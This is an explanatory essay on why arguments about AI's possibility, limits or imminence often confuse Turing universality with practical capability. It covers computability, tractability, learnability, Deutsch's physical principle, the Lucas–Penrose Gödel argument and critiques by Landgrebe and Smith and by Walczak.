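# Confusing computational universality with general capability in arguments about AI

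## What a machine can compute, compute quickly, and learn

Computational universality, or Turing completeness, is the ability to carry out any computation that any computer can, given unlimited time and memory. Nearly every programming language has it, and so do some systems far simpler than a computer. General capability, by contrast, is the ability to do or learn a wide range of useful tasks well, within real limits of time, memory and data. Arguments about artificial intelligence often draw conclusions about capability from universality, or from a related theorem about what programs can compute or learn. People have used such arguments to claim that powerful AI must be possible, that nobody can make it safe, and that it can never exist.

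A system called Rule 110 shows how much universality can differ from capability. It is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, that all update together repeatedly. A 0 becomes a 1 if the cell to its right holds a 1, a 1 becomes a 0 if the cells on both sides hold 1s, and all other cells stay the same. Cook's *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009) gives an explicit method for translating any program and its input into a starting row, such that a certain string of 14 digits eventually appears in the row if and only if the program finishes. The Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours, is also universal. In principle, either system can compute whatever a supercomputer can. But Rule 110 is not a practical way to keep accounts, and people don't worry about it being dangerous.

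Rule 110 will play chess if somebody first writes a chess program, translates it into a very long starting row of 0s and 1s, and then waits for it to run. Universality describes what a system can do once it has the right program, but doesn't provide that program.

### Turing machines and universal machines

The British mathematician Alan Turing devised the Turing machine in 1936, before electronic computers existed, to prove that no mechanical procedure could settle every question in logic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes it, the machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, with one symbol to a square. At each step it scans one square. The current state and the scanned symbol determine what it writes there, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The program is the table of these rules. Two rules are enough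 to print 0101… forever on a blank tape. In state one, the machine writes 0, moves right and enters state two. In state two, it writes 1, moves right and returns to state one.

Turing's definition gives the machine unlimited tape and as much time as it needs, so that no function is excluded merely for lack of memory or time. This makes the negative results very strong, because if no Turing machine can compute a function, no computer that anyone ever builds will compute it either. The positive results are correspondingly weak, since a function counts as computable even if computing it would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

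A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine. Turing's version keeps two regions on its tape. One holds the rules of the machine to be imitated, written out as text, and the other holds a running record of that machine's tape, position and state. The universal machine repeatedly finds the latest state and symbol in the record, searches the text for the matching rule, applies it, and writes out the updated record. Modern computers also store programs alongside data, which is why one laptop can run both a spreadsheet and a game.

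To prove some other system universal, one shows that it can imitate a machine of this kind, which requires a way to encode the program into the system and decode the answer afterwards. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, insist that the encoder and decoder be computationally simpler than the computation credited to the system, because otherwise they may be doing all the computing themselves. The same problem arises in an old puzzle in the philosophy of mind. Any waterfall passes through an enormous number of states, so with suitable labels its motion can stand for a game of chess, and some philosophers have concluded that whether something computes depends only on how an observer describes it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, replies by asking how one would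 use a waterfall to choose a chess move. The program that turned positions into states of the water, and states of the water back into moves, would almost certainly have to work out the moves itself, and so would play just as well without the waterfall.

Even honest universality does not guarantee that a system can host patterns that copy themselves. Cotler and colleagues give a counterexample, a row of cells in which small moving "heads" compute as Turing machines do, each leaving arrows on the cells it has crossed. A head stops permanently if it runs into another head or another head's territory. A single head can carry out any computation, but no head can pass information to another, and they prove that self-replication, in any non-trivial sense, cannot occur. Every universal programming language has programs that print their own text, and a universal computer in this system could likewise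 print a full description of itself, but it could never build a copy of itself.

The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method of computation. It is named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, who independently reached an equivalent definition of computability. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an effective method as a finite list of exact instructions that gives the result in a finite number of steps, that a person could in principle follow with only paper and pencil, and that demands no insight or ingenuity. Nobody can strictly prove the thesis, because the idea of an effective method is informal. The evidence for it is still very good, since several very different definitions of computability turned out to cover exactly the same functions as Turing's, and no one has found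 a counterexample. But the thesis is only about what a person could compute by following instructions. Claims about brains, or about physical objects in general, often go by the same name, but they need premises of their own.

### The halting problem

There are problems that no Turing machine can solve. The best known is determining whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input.

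Suppose a program H could always correctly determine whether a given program stops on a given input. We could then use H to build another program, D. D takes the text of any program and runs H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops. So when D is given its own text, it runs forever if H outputs "stops", and it stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

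The halting problem is therefore undecidable, meaning that no single program answers it correctly for every input. A program can still answer it correctly for some inputs. A checker can recognise, for example, that a program with no loops stops. If the checker is allowed to answer "don't know", it can classify many programs correctly without making a mistake. Whether a program stops within a million steps is decidable, by running it for that many steps.

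Most other undecidability results follow from this one by reduction, which means turning any instance of the halting problem into an instance of the new problem. Take the question of whether a program will ever print a 0. One can change any program so that it prints some other symbol in place of each 0, then prints a single 0 just before stopping. A perfect checker for printing 0s would then also be a perfect checker for halting, which doesn't exist. Like the halting result, these proofs rule out only a checker that is right about every program.

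### Four separate questions

To get from "a machine could do this" to "this machine will do this", one has to answer four questions about the task:

- Is it computable? That is, does any program always finish with the right answer, however long it takes?
- Can this model represent it? Is there some setting of the model's parameters that does the job?
- Can the model do it in feasible time?
- Can a learner arrive at it from a feasible amount of data, by a feasible procedure?

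Showing that a machine can compute something does not show that it can compute it quickly or learn to do it. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts doubts about language models along almost the same lines, with an extra category for the view that human language is not a computation at all. Surprisingly many of the arguments turned out to be about learning, including some that seemed to be about computability or the design of the model.

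Older and newer language models differ most plainly in what they can represent. An n-gram model predicts the next word from a fixed number of preceding words. Guerzhoy points out that no such model can add two arbitrary whole numbers, however much training data it has, because long enough numbers won't fit in its window. Neural networks are much less limited. The universal approximation theorems, in their classic form, show that for any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs and any margin of error, some network with enough units approximates the function within that margin. So it is rarely safe to argue that a neural network could not contain a model of the world, or of cause and effect. But the theorems don't guarantee that the network is small enough to build or that training would find the right weights.

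### Feasible time

Almost everything people want computers to do is computable. Aaronson stresses that people usually need to know how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n*² steps. Finding the prime factors of an *n*-digit number by trying every possible divisor takes about 2ⁿ. There are much faster ways to factor, but the number of steps in the fastest one Aaronson could cite for ordinary computers still grows faster than any polynomial.

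Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, such as *n*² or *n*³. This definition is a little artificial, since a method that took *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps would count as efficient but be useless. It is also uninformative about a single problem of fixed size. Perfect chess on the ordinary board takes perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, which is technically a constant. In practice, though, the definition has separated usable methods from unusable ones remarkably well.

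A letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956, which Aaronson discusses at length, shows how much depends on speed. No program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. But a program can decide whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols by trying every string up to that length. With *n* = 1,000 there are about 10³⁰¹ strings to try, so the universe would run down long before the search finished. Gödel asked whether a faster method might need only about *n* or *n*² steps. If so, the undecidability results would hardly matter to working mathematicians, since a machine could find any proof short enough for a person to read. Computer scientists now know this as the question of whether P equals NP, or roughly whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most believe the answer is no, and Guerzhoy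 lists that belief among the field's widely held but unproven assumptions.

Whether a machine is universal doesn't depend on how fast it runs. According to Neary and Woods (2011), *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, the best known simulations on some of the smallest universal machines were exponentially slow for decades. If the slowdown were 2 to the power of the number of steps, a program of 100 steps would take some 40,000 years on a computer that performs a billion billion operations a second. The best known simulation on Rule 110 was also exponentially slow. The original construction used an intermediate system in which it was very hard to determine which symbols were adjacent, so it had to store numbers as runs of identical marks, and a number of 30 binary digits can need a billion marks. Neary and Woods found a way around this obstacle, and Rule 110, which was already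 known to be universal, is now known to run programs with only a polynomial slowdown.

Aaronson gives an extreme example, a lookup table that could pass the Turing test. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a program. Human conversations are finite, so we can assume a generous maximum length, say 10²⁰ bits. The table would list every possible conversation up to that length and, beside each one, what a particular person would say next. A program that only looked up its replies would pass the test as reliably as that person would. The table is finite, so the task is computable, and an argument from computability alone can't show that machines will never pass.

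The table is also far too large to build. A conversation limited to 300 bits, less than forty characters of ordinary text, already has about 10⁹⁰ possible histories, while the visible universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Since the table would still work in principle, someone who holds that no computer could ever talk like a person has to claim that every program for the job would be astronomically large or slow, or say that passing the test would not amount to thinking. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence that every such program would be that large or slow, and little prospect of a proof. The chatbots now in everyday use, which run on ordinary data-centre hardware, make it look even less likely. But an optimist who points out that human conversation is computable "in principle" has established only as much as the table does, which is almost nothing about any machine one could build.

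Most proofs that a problem is intractable concern the worst case. They show that no fast method handles every input, but the hard inputs may never come up in practice. Aaronson gives the example of deciding whether a large number is composite, meaning that it has divisors other than 1 and itself. People find this very hard in general, but anyone can see that 432,150 is composite because it ends in 0. A problem can also be hard for some methods and easy for others. Clearly, 1,001 pigeons won't fit into 1,000 holes with one to a hole, but if the puzzle is written as a formula in logic, large classes of algorithms provably need exponential time to confirm it. Guerzhoy names the gap between worst-case and average-case results as one of the usual reasons why formal arguments against language models fall short of proof. Typical cases can still be hard, and cryptography depends on problems that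 stay hard when the inputs are chosen at random.

### Learning from feasible data

A fast program for a task might exist but be too hard to find. The mathematician Gil Kalai raised with Aaronson the possibility that an efficient program could pass the Turing test, but that finding it would take exponential resources. Nearly all modern AI systems learn, and for such systems finding a program matters as much as running it. Learning is also part of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015) wanted an intelligent machine to pick up new concepts about as fast as a person with similar background knowledge, so that a machine that has grasped addition should not struggle with subtraction. Rule 110 does not learn anything unless its starting row encodes a program that learns.

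The number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence is its sample complexity. The simplest theorem about it comes from a framework that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, and Aaronson gives a short proof. Suppose the learner is after a rule that answers yes or no to each input, and that the true rule belongs to some finite class *H* of candidates. The learner sees examples picked independently at random, each with its correct answer, and chooses any rule in *H* that fits them all. It wants a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of future inputs, and it will accept a probability δ of ending up with something worse. Then this many examples are enough:

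m = (ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here |*H*| is the number of rules in the class and ln is the natural logarithm. In the derivation, a rule is bad if it is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time. A bad rule gets a single random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets *m* of them right with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the data is at most |*H*| × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

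Suppose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so that the learner must be right at least 90% of the time in at least 95% of attempts. Let the inputs be strings of 20 bits, of which there are 1,048,576, and let *H* contain every possible yes-or-no function of them. Each input can get either answer, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 functions, and the logarithm of that number is about 727,000. The formula gives roughly 7.3 million examples, about seven times the number of inputs. This is more than necessary. If all inputs are equally common, about 2.4 million random draws leave only about a tenth of them unseen, and a rule that fits everything seen can't be wrong much more often than that. But the learner is just memorising. For any input it hasn't seen, exactly half of the functions that fit the data give yes and half give no. This is the basis of the no-free-lunch theorem, the result that every learning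 method does equally well when averaged evenly over all possible problems.

Now let *H* contain only the functions that some program of at most 1,000 bits can compute. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ such programs, the logarithm of that number is about 694, and the formula gives roughly 7,000 examples. This result does not depend on the size of the inputs, so 7,000 examples would be enough for strings of 20 bits or of 20 million. The difference comes from an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some explanations over others that fit equally well. Here the preference is for rules with a short program, and the guarantee holds only if the true rule has one.

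A learner that needs few examples may still need a great deal of computing, because the formula assumes that the learner can find a rule that fits. Trying every program of up to 1,000 bits means about 10³⁰¹ trials, and some of the programs will run forever, with no sure way of telling which. Faster searches exist for some classes of rules, but apparently not for all. Aaronson cites work by Michael Kearns and Valiant on learning the grammar of a simple formal language from examples of correct and incorrect sentences. Any polynomial-time method for finding a grammar that fits would also give a polynomial-time method for breaking widely used codes such as RSA. Another example is a pseudorandom function, which uses a short secret key to produce answers that no efficient procedure can tell from coin flips. If the key has 1,000 bits, about 7,000 examples are again enough to determine the function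 to 90% accuracy, but a learner that could predict the next answer in reasonable time would have broken the function's security. So, if the basic assumptions of cryptography hold, some rules are unlearnable purely for lack of computing time, even when the learner has all the necessary data. These are worst-case results about whole classes of rules, and they do not establish whether any particular task, such as holding a conversation, is hard.

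A neural network's weights can vary continuously, which makes the class of rules infinite and the simple theorem's formula unusable as it stands. The usual solution is to replace the logarithm of |*H*| with the class's VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. There are infinitely many rules of the form "yes if the number lies between *a* and *b*", but their VC dimension is only 2, because no such rule can answer yes, no, yes to three numbers in increasing order. A finite number of examples is enough if the VC dimension is finite, but if it is infinite, there are sources of data for which no number of examples is enough.

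The theorem's other assumption, that future inputs come from the same source as the examples, is harder to repair, and Aaronson considers it the theorem's most serious drawback. The theorem applies to a student who crams for an exam with last year's problems, but not to Einstein predicting phenomena unlike anything yet observed. Aaronson knew of no mathematical theory that covered predictions like Einstein's.

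## The argument that machines can think because brains are physical

Whatever Einstein did to predict the bending of starlight, he did it with a brain, and a brain is a physical object. Many people conclude that a computer could do it too. Their argument has four steps:

1. A human brain is a finite physical system that follows the laws of physics.
2. A universal computer with enough time and memory can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as anyone wants.
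3. So there is a program that responds to every situation as a particular brain would.
4. People are generally intelligent because of what their brains do, so a computer running that program would be generally intelligent as well.

This is the standard argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Step 1 is an empirical claim that almost all scientists accept, and step 3 follows from the first two. Step 4 is fairly safe if "intelligent" refers to what a system can do, not whether it feels anything. Most of the dispute is about step 2.

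People often treat step 2 as if Turing had proved it. He proved that a universal machine can imitate every other Turing machine, which covers brains only if a Turing machine can do what brains do. Even John Searle, a philosopher famous for criticising AI, wrote in 1992 that Church's thesis trivially implies that a digital computer can simulate the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this because the thesis is about pencil-and-paper methods, and the arguments for it don't support a claim about simulating brains. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI consciousness, criticises the same mistake, which the philosopher Jack Copeland has called the "Church–Turing fallacy".

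### Deutsch's physical principle

The British physicist David Deutsch supplied the missing premise in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). He proposed as a principle of physics that a universal computing machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system". These systems include anything one could experiment on. "Perfectly" means that no experiment could distinguish the machine's results from the system's, even statistically, once the inputs and outputs have matching labels. A machine operating by finite means cannot move infinitely many parts at once or follow an infinitely long rule.

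In this strict form, the principle is false for a Turing machine in classical physics. A classical object can be in any of a continuum of states, and there aren't enough finite inputs to describe them all. Deutsch therefore designed a universal quantum computer, whose bits can be in combinations of 0 and 1 with continuously varying weights. He proved that it can perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space (roughly, one with finitely many distinguishable states).

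Deutsch's proof starts from the operations of an ordinary Turing machine plus a few rotations of a single bit. The angles are irrational multiples of π, so repeating the rotations can approximate any other rotation as closely as desired, and Deutsch extends this to any number of bits. To get from very good approximations to a perfect simulation, he uses the third law of thermodynamics, which implies that no real system can be completely isolated from its surroundings. The system's behaviour is therefore always slightly random, and the quantum computer can match it exactly by choosing at random, with the right probabilities, from a finite list of processes it can carry out.

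This is a theorem about quantum theory. Whether all finite systems in the real universe satisfy its assumptions is a question for physics, and Deutsch wrote that it "must remain open" until physicists knew more. He had some evidence from black hole theory, which implies that a region enclosed by a surface of a given area has only finitely many distinguishable states. Nearly twenty years later, the physicist Michael Nielsen wrote in *Interesting problems* that he knew of no proof of the principle for either the standard model of particle physics or general relativity, and of no seriously proposed theory that violates it.

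Step 2 of the argument about brains is a hypothesis about physics, and a fairly plausible one. It doesn't need a perfect simulation, since intelligence doesn't depend on the hundredth decimal place of a voltage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a weaker thesis that would be enough, that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. This is still an open question, but the known possible counterexamples seem physically unlikely. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that an ordinary wave equation can lead from a computable starting state to behaviour that violates the thesis, but nobody knows whether such starting states are physically possible. Chandaria and colleagues mention Hava Siegelmann's argument that neural networks with real-valued weights can compute things that no Turing machine can. The weights would have to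 be exact to infinitely many digits, and the slightest noise in a neuron would obscure all but the first few.

### From possible to imminent

In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, Deutsch used the argument to conclude that AGI "must be possible". He also wrote that the field "has made no progress whatever" in six decades, and criticised people who thought AGI was imminent. His assessment of the field is long out of date, but he was right to separate whether AGI is possible from how soon it will be built. The laws of physics were the same in the Middle Ages, so AGI was just as possible in principle then, though nobody could build a calculator. The argument therefore gives no basis for predicting when AGI will arrive.

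Arguing that AGI is near requires a premise about speed, which is easy to add without noticing. According to *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025), people who regard the mind as a computation typically rely, explicitly or not, on an "Extended or Physical" Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a digital computer can *efficiently* simulate every physical process. But Deutsch's principle is only about whether a simulation exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the extended thesis is a separate empirical hypothesis, which holds that a Turing machine is at most polynomially slower than any other device. Researchers still debate whether quantum computers refute it.

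The difference in computing resources could be enormous. Writing down the quantum state of 300 particles, each with two possible states, can take about 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the visible universe, and a brain has roughly 10²⁶ particles. Probably nobody needs to simulate a brain in that much detail. Chandaria and colleagues cite physicist Max Tegmark's calculation that quantum effects in the brain vanish within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while neural activity takes a thousandth of a second or more. Some researchers dispute his figures, but the mainstream view is that an ordinary, non-quantum simulation would be enough. Neuroscience would have to establish how much detail such a simulation could leave out, and universality doesn't help answer that question.

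Brains are better evidence about the resources general intelligence requires. About 1.4 kilograms of tissue can hold a conversation in real time, so those resources can't be astronomical on every kind of hardware. But this doesn't reveal what program would make a computer generally intelligent, or show that existing methods will find it. People sometimes cite the universal approximation theorems to argue that today's neural networks will reach AGI if developers make them large enough, but those theorems don't show that training would find the right weights.

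### Gödel's theorem and human insight

Some opponents of the argument deny that any program could do everything a mind does. Lucas gave the best-known reason in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), using a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms with rules for deriving theorems. For any consistent formal system S that can do basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence G that amounts to "S cannot prove this sentence". If S could prove G, it would contradict itself. Since S is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true.

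The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that every machine corresponds to a formal system. A machine has a finite number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation, which we can write down as axioms and rules. The arithmetical statements that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of the system, and its Gödel sentence, G, is not among them. Lucas argued that people can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, so a person can't be that machine. Adding G to the axioms only produces a new machine with a new G, and even a machine that keeps adding such sentences forever has one. Lucas compares this to a game in which his opponent must first specify a particular machine, and Lucas then finds something that it can't do.

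The weak point is the claim that people can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true *if S is consistent*, and S can prove that conditional statement too. To assert G itself, one has to know that S is consistent. If S is a complete description of Lucas's reasoning, he has to know that his own reasoning is consistent, but Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So Lucas can't do anything here that a machine couldn't. Krajewski (2020), a critic of the argument, accepts that it follows from Gödel's theorems that we can't prove our own consistency.

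Lucas anticipated this objection, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets out his answers. He said that people contradict themselves by mistake and usually back down when they notice, whereas an inconsistent machine would affirm anything, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. He also suggested that we may have to assume our own consistency in order to think. But a contradiction could go unnoticed, and the assumption that we are consistent could be false even if we can't avoid making it. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a different objection, that writing down G requires a full understanding of the system, and a system equivalent to a human mind might be too complicated for any human to understand.

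Another critic, Whiteley, proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone except Lucas can consistently say that it is true, but this does not show that everyone else has a different kind of mind from his.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, published in 1989 and 1994. He accepts that brains are physical but rejects step 2, concluding that brains must use some physics that no computer can simulate. His first argument shows at most that mathematicians don't use a method they can know to be sound, meaning one that never proves anything false. They might still use a sound method without being able to know it is sound, or one that occasionally makes mistakes.

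Penrose had a second argument, which the philosopher David Chalmers considered much more interesting in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995). Suppose a mathematician knows that she is equivalent to some system F. She is sure that her reasoning is sound, so she is sure that F is sound and remains so when she adds the statement "I am F". She can therefore accept the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system. But the enlarged system, which now describes her, can't prove that sentence, so she can't be equivalent to F. Chalmers replied that the mistake is her certainty that she is sound. A reasoner who claims to know this can reach the same kind of contradiction without assuming anything about machines.

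Even if Lucas were right, his argument would put little limit on what AI can do. He allowed that people might build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and that machines might outdo people at nearly everything. A machine whose only weakness was that it couldn't prove its own Gödel sentence would count as an AGI on most definitions.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) presents a more recent objection: if consciousness has real effects on the physical world, then no purely computational system can replicate everything that a conscious person does. But pain makes people pull their hands away from fires, and a computer can easily reproduce that behaviour. The objection therefore holds only if consciousness has effects that no computation could reproduce, which is the point in dispute. A simulation that doesn't preserve whatever organisation mental states depend on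 might not be conscious, as Chandaria and colleagues recognise, but it could still do a person's work.

### Can anyone obtain the model?

In their October 2026 essay *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith agree that the mind is physical but hold that AGI is impossible. They argue that computers can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system such as a human being in a natural and social environment.

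The formal part of Landgrebe and Smith's case concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history is the same as the average over all possible histories. They give the example of a bet that multiplies a gambler's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across many gamblers grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But over many rounds a single gambler's wealth typically shrinks by about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949, so almost everyone loses nearly everything. The process is therefore not ergodic, and a gambler who relied on the average across gamblers would badly misjudge the future. Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine learning has a similar problem, because its guarantees require future data to come from the same source as the training data, and human life never satisfies that condition.

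But a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to model; two lines of arithmetic were enough to model the bet. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, so their case depends on the further claim that such systems lack patterns regular enough to model. A learner can also succeed without a guarantee that it will. Almost any paragraph that somebody types into a chatbot is new, and chatbots routinely handle such paragraphs, contrary to Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines won't cope with sequences of text absent from their training material.

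They say the argument from physics "establishes nothing" against their thesis, and give three reasons. The first is that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. That is true, but a conjecture can have good evidence behind it.

Landgrebe and Smith's second reason is better. Simulating a brain from the laws of physics would require the right equations and the starting state of some 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure. But they add that they don't claim the dynamics of complex systems are uncomputable once known, and they later grant "in-principle computational adequacy". The physical argument was only supposed to establish that, and if they grant it, they can't also maintain that AGI is "mathematically impossible". They can still maintain that nobody will ever find the program, and they are right that the physical argument doesn't refute this.

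That narrower claim needs its own evidence. The number of particles in a brain shows only that nobody will copy it particle by particle. DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 without any model of Lee's neurons, and evolution produced brains without solving equations.

The third reason is that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one history and couldn't predict an open-ended world. But people can't predict an open-ended world either. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. An exact simulation that received the same inputs would respond the same way.

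The rest of the essay attacks the evidence from benchmarks. For example, in February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems from a popular programming test and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the solutions from memory, which would inflate their scores. Some of the flaws would lower scores instead, because the tests rejected correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith concede that a bad test doesn't show that a model lacks the ability.

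### Hassabis's conjecture about learning

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has gone further than Deutsch and conjectured that classical (non-quantum) computers can efficiently learn any pattern found in nature. This doesn't follow from Deutsch's principle, which concerns only whether a suitable program exists, not whether a learner can find it from examples in a feasible time. Pseudorandom functions, for instance, are quick to compute, but if the basic assumptions of cryptography hold, no learner can predict them in a feasible time.

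These functions also show that the conjecture needs some restriction. A laptop running one is a physical object, just like a protein, so if "found in nature" covers laptops, the conjecture contradicts those assumptions. The conjecture is more plausible if it covers only patterns that nobody designed to be hard to find. Even then, it is a claim about what natural processes tend to produce, and no theorem proves or refutes it.

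Walczak, in *Demis Hassabis Is Wrong About Computability*, quotes Hassabis as saying on a podcast that perhaps everything in the universe is "computationally tractable, if you look at it in the right way". His evidence includes DeepMind's AlphaFold, which learned to predict the shapes of proteins from known examples. He thinks such successes go far beyond what complexity theorists would have expected of classical computers. But most of the theorists' negative results are about the worst case, and the proteins in living cells may be far easier to predict. AlphaFold is good evidence that those proteins have learnable patterns, but weaker evidence about the rest of nature. Hassabis also acknowledges that his colleagues in quantum computing would say that only a quantum computer can simulate quantum systems.

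Walczak objects that AlphaGo could test its moves in simulated games because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas nobody can simulate whether an audience will laugh at a new joke or whether a line of research will prove useful in twenty years. This is a reasonable worry about learning, since feedback on such questions is slow and scarce. But it isn't evidence that anything is uncomputable, despite the title of the piece. People also learn to tell jokes from limited feedback. Nobody understands how they do it, but that doesn't show that a program couldn't.

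So anyone who thinks that no computer could ever match a person has to explain what brains do that computers can't even approximate. This is a serious challenge, and neither Lucas nor Penrose has met it. But the only method the physical argument offers is to copy a brain, and it sets no useful limit on the resources or development time that would take. Hassabis's conjecture would help more with method, because it would mean that learning from examples can work. It still wouldn't show when machines will match people, because "efficiently" allows for any polynomial, however large, and somebody would have to find the right learning algorithm and collect the right data.

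## David Deutsch's argument that AI cannot surpass human understanding

Deutsch expects somebody to build an AGI one day, but he doesn't think it could understand anything that people can't. His argument, which he published in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), goes roughly like this:

1. A human brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program that any other computer can, apart from limits of speed and memory.
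2. People are also "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained.
3. Universality has no degrees, because no mind can understand more than everything.
4. So an AI could differ from people only in its speed, its memory and what it happens to know.
5. People can use technology to increase their own speed and memory, and they can learn whatever the AI knows.

If this is right, no AI could ever be as far above people as people are above ants.

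Deutsch was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes his answer. Deutsch argues that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. Einstein said, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If no amount of automation would help, Deutsch thinks Rees is in effect claiming that part of the world has no explanation, and that this is no better than believing in the supernatural.

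In *David Deutsch*, a 2022 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch addresses the possibility that some ideas or feelings require special hardware that people don't have. He asks us to imagine someone born without whatever part of the brain enables people to love. He argues that this part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed the right signals and adjusted the chemicals could replace it. In the same way, people could add any special hardware that gave an AI or an alien an extra kind of insight.

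### Two kinds of universality

Step 1 is fairly safe, since a person with enough paper and time can follow any program's instructions. But people can follow instructions without understanding what they are computing, so a person could work through an AI's program without understanding any of the AI's ideas. One participant in the online discussion says that, with an infinite notebook and infinite time, they could probably compute A(5,5), a value of the Ackermann function with far too many digits to write out in the visible universe, and still have no real grasp of the result. Another cites Searle's "Chinese room", in which somebody who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by looking up rules.

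Deutsch's defenders reply that he never equated understanding with computation. One of them, alanf, points out that Deutsch considers whether there might be "levels of universality" between an AI and a universal explainer, which he wouldn't need to do if every universal computer were a universal explainer. An explainer in Deutsch's sense has to notice problems, guess at explanations and criticise its guesses. A laptop is a universal computer, but it does none of this without the right program.

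Deutsch was still making this distinction on 24 September 2025, when he spoke by video link with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at an event in Berlin. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", and that we recognise people as general intelligences by their stories. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity* reports a test that Altman proposed. A future model, GPT-8, would have to work out a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists have sought for about a century, and explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him, but no human has passed that test. Physicists could presumably learn the theory from GPT-8 afterwards, as Deutsch would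 expect, but GPT-8 would have discovered it. In July 2026, Deutsch led a discussion on the "Limitations of the LLM [large language model] Paradigm" for the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme.

The theory of computation supports only step 1, so step 2 needs its own support. Deutsch first argues that denying step 2 amounts to believing in the supernatural. But Rees suggested that parts of reality might have explanations that brains like ours can't grasp, not that they have no explanation. Quantum theory isn't supernatural just because chimpanzees can't grasp it. Deutsch would say that people, unlike chimpanzees, are universal explainers, but whether people are is the point in dispute.

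His second reason is that creativity, consciousness and related abilities seem to have arrived together in humans, in a single "jump to universality", and he knows of no plausible argument that they come at different levels. This is thin evidence, as Deutsch acknowledges. He writes "My guess is that every AI is a person", and says he only "tentatively" assumes that the abilities can't exist separately.

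Step 2 is also hard to test, because nobody can produce an idea that people can't think of. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* takes Rees's side, on the grounds that natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. (Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, also thinks human intelligence is specialised.) But people understand a good deal about black holes, even though such understanding gave their ancestors no advantage, so an ability can reach much further than the purpose it evolved for. Neither side has a good way of finding out how much further.

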